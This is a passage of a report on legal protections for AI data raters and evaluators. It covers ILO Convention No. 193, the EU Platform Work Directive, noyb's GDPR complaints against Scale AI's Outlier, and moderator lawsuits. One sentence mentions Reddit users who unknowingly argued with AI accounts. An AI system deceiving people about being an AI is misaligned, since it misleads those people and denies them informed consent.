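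A platform can't avoid the minimum wage just by calling someone self-employed. Under Article 9 of ILO Convention No. 193, states must classify workers mainly by the facts of how they work and get paid. De Stefano argues that the label should not decide a worker's status if the worker can't negotiate prices, build up their own clients or choose how to work. Many raters fit that description. But the ILO's *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work* confirms that the treaty doesn't require states to classify all platform workers as employees, so some raters will remain self-employed even after a careful check.

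Under Articles 13 to 15, a platform must tell people before they start work which automated systems will monitor them, evaluate them or make decisions about their work, and how these systems affect their working conditions. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant automated decisions that harm their access to work, and for a review if an automated system withholds their pay or closes their account. The Outlier worker who waited three months for a manager to restore an account could have asked for both.

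De Stefano's summary describes this as "meaningful human review", but the treaty's wording is weaker. It requires a review "as appropriate" and "appropriate human involvement", and states may take a worker's employment status into account. Article 15 also covers only decisions by automated systems, so someone who gets an unfair quality score from a human rater can't use it to demand an explanation. A platform might also refuse to reveal how its scoring works by citing Article 24, which requires states to protect commercially sensitive information.

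Article 16 limits what platforms may do with workers' personal data and gives workers the right to see, correct and erase it, subject to record-keeping laws. It doesn't specify what happens to a rating that a developer has already used to train a model.

### Outsourcing and the date the treaty takes effect

Article 24 requires states to divide responsibility between platforms and intermediaries, the companies that supply workers to platforms. This could prevent disputes like the one in which Sama and OpenAI each pointed to the other's role in Kenyan labellers' pay. But the Convention would be hard to apply to OpenAI, which was the customer, because the definitions of platform and intermediary don't obviously include customers. Article 4 does allow states to give safety duties to "other relevant actors", which could include an AI developer that orders the work. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark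 Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational corporations should be accountable for data workers' wellbeing, but the Convention leaves most of that to national governments.

Governments will also have less guidance than expected. According to RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and other forms of solidarity economy, negotiators ran out of time to finish a Recommendation with detailed advice on putting the treaty into practice.

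The Convention binds only states that ratify it, and takes effect twelve months after two states register their ratifications, so even immediate ratification would not have brought it into force before June 2027. In September 2026, unions in Mauritius were still asking the labour minister to ratify, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The law firm Littler expects dozens of countries to ratify, including EU members, but thinks the United States is unlikely to (Littler's *ILO adopts convention governing platform workers*). A rater in Missouri may therefore never benefit directly from it, although Scale AI and many of its customers are American.

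### Four people under the Convention

The table shows how the Convention would apply to four people in a country that had ratified it and made no exceptions.

| Protection | Employed rater on a platform | Self-employed annotator on a platform | Workshop participant who gets a voucher | Unpaid voter on a leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered at all | Yes | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Minimum wage | Yes, if the country has one | No, unless the state extends it | No | No |
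| Prompt payment of what is owed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Health and safety | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Explanation of automated decisions | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Access to personal data | Yes | Yes | Only under other laws | Only under other laws |

Employed raters have the most protection, but only if a platform is involved. A rater who labels text in an office, on tasks assigned by a manager, may not be a platform worker and would then rely on ordinary employment law, which already covers employees in most countries.

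Self-employed annotators get most of the same rights, but not a minimum wage or compensation for expenses. They have to pay for a faster computer or internet access themselves, unless national law or the contract provides otherwise. WageIndicator has proposed a "Living Tariff", a minimum rate for self-employed workers based on the cost of living (WageIndicator's *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*). A state could adopt something similar when considering the question that Article 10 leaves open.

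The workshop participant is the hardest case. Suppose a research team finds a participant in Kerala through WhatsApp, promises a 500-rupee voucher and holds a two-hour discussion by video call. The voucher might well count as payment, because the Convention includes money due under a contract, though a gift that nobody promised probably would not. But the team doesn't use automated decision-making to organise the work, so it isn't a digital labour platform.

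If the same team had found the participant through Prolific, which matches people with studies and handles their payment, the Convention would probably apply. The participant would judge the same pictures for the same money but gain a right to prompt payment and safe conditions. This difference makes sense in a treaty about platforms but makes little sense as a rule about what evaluators are owed.

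The Convention doesn't cover people who vote on Arena, people who rate a chatbot's answer with a thumbs up, or the members of r/changemyview who unknowingly argued with AI accounts, because none of them are paid. Any legal protection they have comes mostly from privacy and consumer law.

### The EU Platform Work Directive

The European Union adopted the Platform Work Directive in 2024, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Like the Convention, it covers paid work that a platform organises, including online work. It also applies to platforms based outside the EU if the work takes place in the EU.

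The directive goes further than the Convention on employment status. If the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls someone's work, the law presumes that the person is an employee, and the platform has to prove otherwise. This helps raters because the platform has the records of how its system allocates tasks, which a rater may not be able to show. A rater who wins employee status gains the national minimum wage, paid holiday and the other entitlements of employees in that country, but someone who is genuinely self-employed still gets no minimum rate.

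Its rules on automated management cover self-employed people too. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account, whereas the Convention requires only "appropriate human involvement". The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Platforms may not collect data about workers' emotional state or private conversations. They may not identify a worker by searching a database of many people's biometric data, though they may check a selfie against a photograph the same worker supplied earlier.

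A government can delay these benefits by being late to turn the directive into national law, because workers generally can't sue a private company under an EU directive until then. Raters in two neighbouring countries may therefore have different rights for years. People outside the EU can't rely on the directive at all. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes how John, from Brighton in the UK, saw an advertisement for work with Outlier. Someone who takes the same job in Brighton today can't use the directive because the UK has left the EU, but a worker in France can use it once French law includes it.

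### The complaints against Scale AI

Data-protection law covers more people than labour law because it applies to personal data whether or not anyone has paid for it. The EU's main data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), also applies to companies outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour within the EU.

On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints against Scale AI over its Outlier platform. The group worked with the French association Intérêt à Agir, the research programme DiPLab and the security researchers at Reversing.Works. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* puts the number of Outlier workers at more than 900,000.

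*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) describes complaints that each concern one worker. Two were filed in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Article 77 of the GDPR lets people complain to the regulator where they live or work, and Article 80(1) lets a non-profit group represent them. Normally a single regulator would take the lead, but Scale AI has no main office in the EU, so the four regulators could reach different conclusions.

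The complaints make three allegations. The middle column gives the general rule for each.

| Allegation | General rule in EU law | Scale AI's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier puts trackers on workers' devices and shares data with other companies | A company needs a legal basis, such as consent | Its practices are disclosed and require consent |
| Workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and face videos to a company called Persona | Biometric data used to identify people has extra protection and usually requires explicit consent | It uses such tools to verify identity and prevent fraud |
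| Scale AI did not answer workers' requests for their data | A company must normally answer within a month | It calls the allegations "unfounded and inaccurate" |

The tracking claims are the most detailed. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that a May recording of one Dutch worker's network traffic showed connections to trackers associated with seven services, including LinkedIn, Google and Fullstory. The French complaint alleges that Fullstory logged cursor activity and typing. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says that the complaints describe up to 19 trackers and that DiPLab found the recorded data could be made into a video of a whole work session.

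A connection to a tracker does not by itself show what information the tracker received, so a regulator would need to examine, for example, what Outlier sent to LinkedIn and whether it revealed which task a person was doing. The claim about replayable sessions is more serious, because a recording of everything a rater types can include unfinished thoughts that the rater deleted.

Scale AI also told Reuters that it uses these tools to protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It said a separate tool, which workers choose to turn on, records time and screen activity on some projects. These are plausible reasons for some monitoring, since a client who pays for a physicist's judgement wants to know that the physicist did the work, and people do share or sell accounts. But preventing fraud doesn't explain why an advertising network would need data from a work session. This is more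 sensitive because Meta owns 49% of Scale AI, buys its services and owns Facebook, whose tracker noyb says was also on the site.

Much of the dispute is likely to depend on consent, which the GDPR requires people to give freely. European regulators usually doubt that employees can freely agree to an employer's request, because those who refuse may lose their jobs. Outlier's workers are officially independent contractors, but someone who has to accept face scans before earning anything is in much the same position. If Scale AI relies on a different legal basis, it will have to show that each tool is necessary for its purpose. Identity checks at registration will probably be easier to defend than repeated, unexplained checks.

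These are still allegations, and *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) noted in early November that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. noyb wants them to investigate and consider fines, which would go to the state, though workers can seek compensation separately. The Italian journalist Ciraolo (2026), in *Sfruttati e sorvegliati*, describes a report that accuses Outlier of attracting people with false promises of flexible, well-paid work and then underpaying them. A victory for noyb would not change pay, because data-protection regulators can't order a company to raise its rates.

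### Court cases in Kenya and the United States

Some workers have gone to court over their pay and the effects of the work on their health. In Kenya, people who moderated Facebook posts at the Nairobi office of Sama, which also labelled text for OpenAI, brought the best-known cases. In 2022 a former moderator, Daniel Motaung, sued Sama and Meta, alleging poor pay, inadequate psychological support and retaliation for trying to organise a union. In 2023 more than 180 other moderators sued over the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was a foreign company and had not employed the moderators.

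Kenya's Court of Appeal rejected that argument in September 2024 and allowed both cases against Meta to continue. It ruled only on whether Kenyan courts could hear the claims, not on whether Meta or Sama had mistreated anyone. The ruling still matters to data workers because it means a technology company can't always stay out of court by hiring people through an outsourcing firm. The Convention has no equally clear way to hold the customer responsible.

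The largest early success in the United States was a 2020 settlement in which Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to current and former moderators who said the work had damaged their mental health. Every moderator in the group was to receive at least $1,000, and those with a diagnosis could receive more. Facebook did not admit wrongdoing, so the case set no legal standard for other companies, but it gave employers a figure to compare with the cost of better protection.

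The American cases closest to AI evaluation are against Scale AI. In a suit filed in December 2024, a former Outlier worker alleged that the company wrongly classed its workers as contractors and underpaid them. In January 2025, a group of workers alleged in another suit that writing and reviewing disturbing material had caused them psychological harm and that the company had not protected them properly. Scale AI disputed the claims. The second suit raises a question that Pendse and colleagues ask about red teamers, which is whether people can be harmed by helping to produce harmful material as well as by viewing it. A court would also have to decide what caused a particular worker's symptoms, which surveys of moderators can't show.

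### Should the law treat evaluation as work?

WageIndicator argues that data work for AI is work and deserves protection whatever the contract calls it. One practical reason is that raters can demand more if they act together. But in many countries, self-employed people who agree on a price risk being treated as a cartel under competition law. Article 3 of the Convention requires states to respect the right to collective bargaining in the platform economy, and De Stefano reads it as covering the self-employed. On that reading, self-employed raters could negotiate together without that risk.

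Treating evaluation as work would also make it harder to excuse conditions that people wouldn't accept elsewhere. Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist at DiPLab, says in noyb's announcement that surveillance like Outlier's would be seen as unacceptable in any other job in the EU. A message full of threats can upset a volunteer as much as an employee, so a safety rule that covers only employees leaves out volunteers who face the same risk.

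Employment rules could end small community projects like the Basque chatbot contest. Suppose each of the contest's 12,890 comparisons took two minutes and the organisers had to pay €10 an hour. The wages would total about €4,300, which many research grants could cover, but the organisers would have to send an average of €2.56 to each of roughly 1,680 people. If these people were employees, the university would also need contracts, tax records and perhaps social insurance for about a quarter of an hour's work each. The paperwork would cost far more than the wages, and the organisers might decide not to ask the public at all.

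In some communities, it is hard to say who the employer would be. Masakhane's members, for example, choose their own projects and vote on the agenda. Requiring such a network to have an employer could give a university or funder more control over it.

Convention No. 193 largely avoids these problems because it covers only paid work through platforms. Governments can also exclude limited categories of platforms or workers if applying the rules would cause substantial problems, but they must consult employers and workers and explain their reasons to the ILO. A small non-profit platform for an endangered language would be a reasonable candidate for exclusion.

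But a law that protects only paid people can give organisers a reason not to pay. If Arena paid voters a few cents each, it might become a digital labour platform under the Convention, with duties on safety, data and account closures. It has none of these duties while it pays nothing. A cautious university lawyer might likewise advise a team to replace its vouchers with a thank-you letter, which would leave participants without payment or protection.

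Governments should set separate conditions for different protections. Warnings about disturbing content, a right to stop and clear information about data cost little to provide, so every organiser should offer them to paid and unpaid participants alike. Minimum wages and social insurance could apply once someone works regular hours or depends on the income. Governments should also consider who benefits from the work, or a large company could avoid the rules by asking a small charity to run its evaluation. Under such rules, a Basque speaker who compared eight answers would remain a volunteer. The project leads at the three disability organisations, who spent three to four months organising image libraries that any developer can use, would have a good claim to wages.
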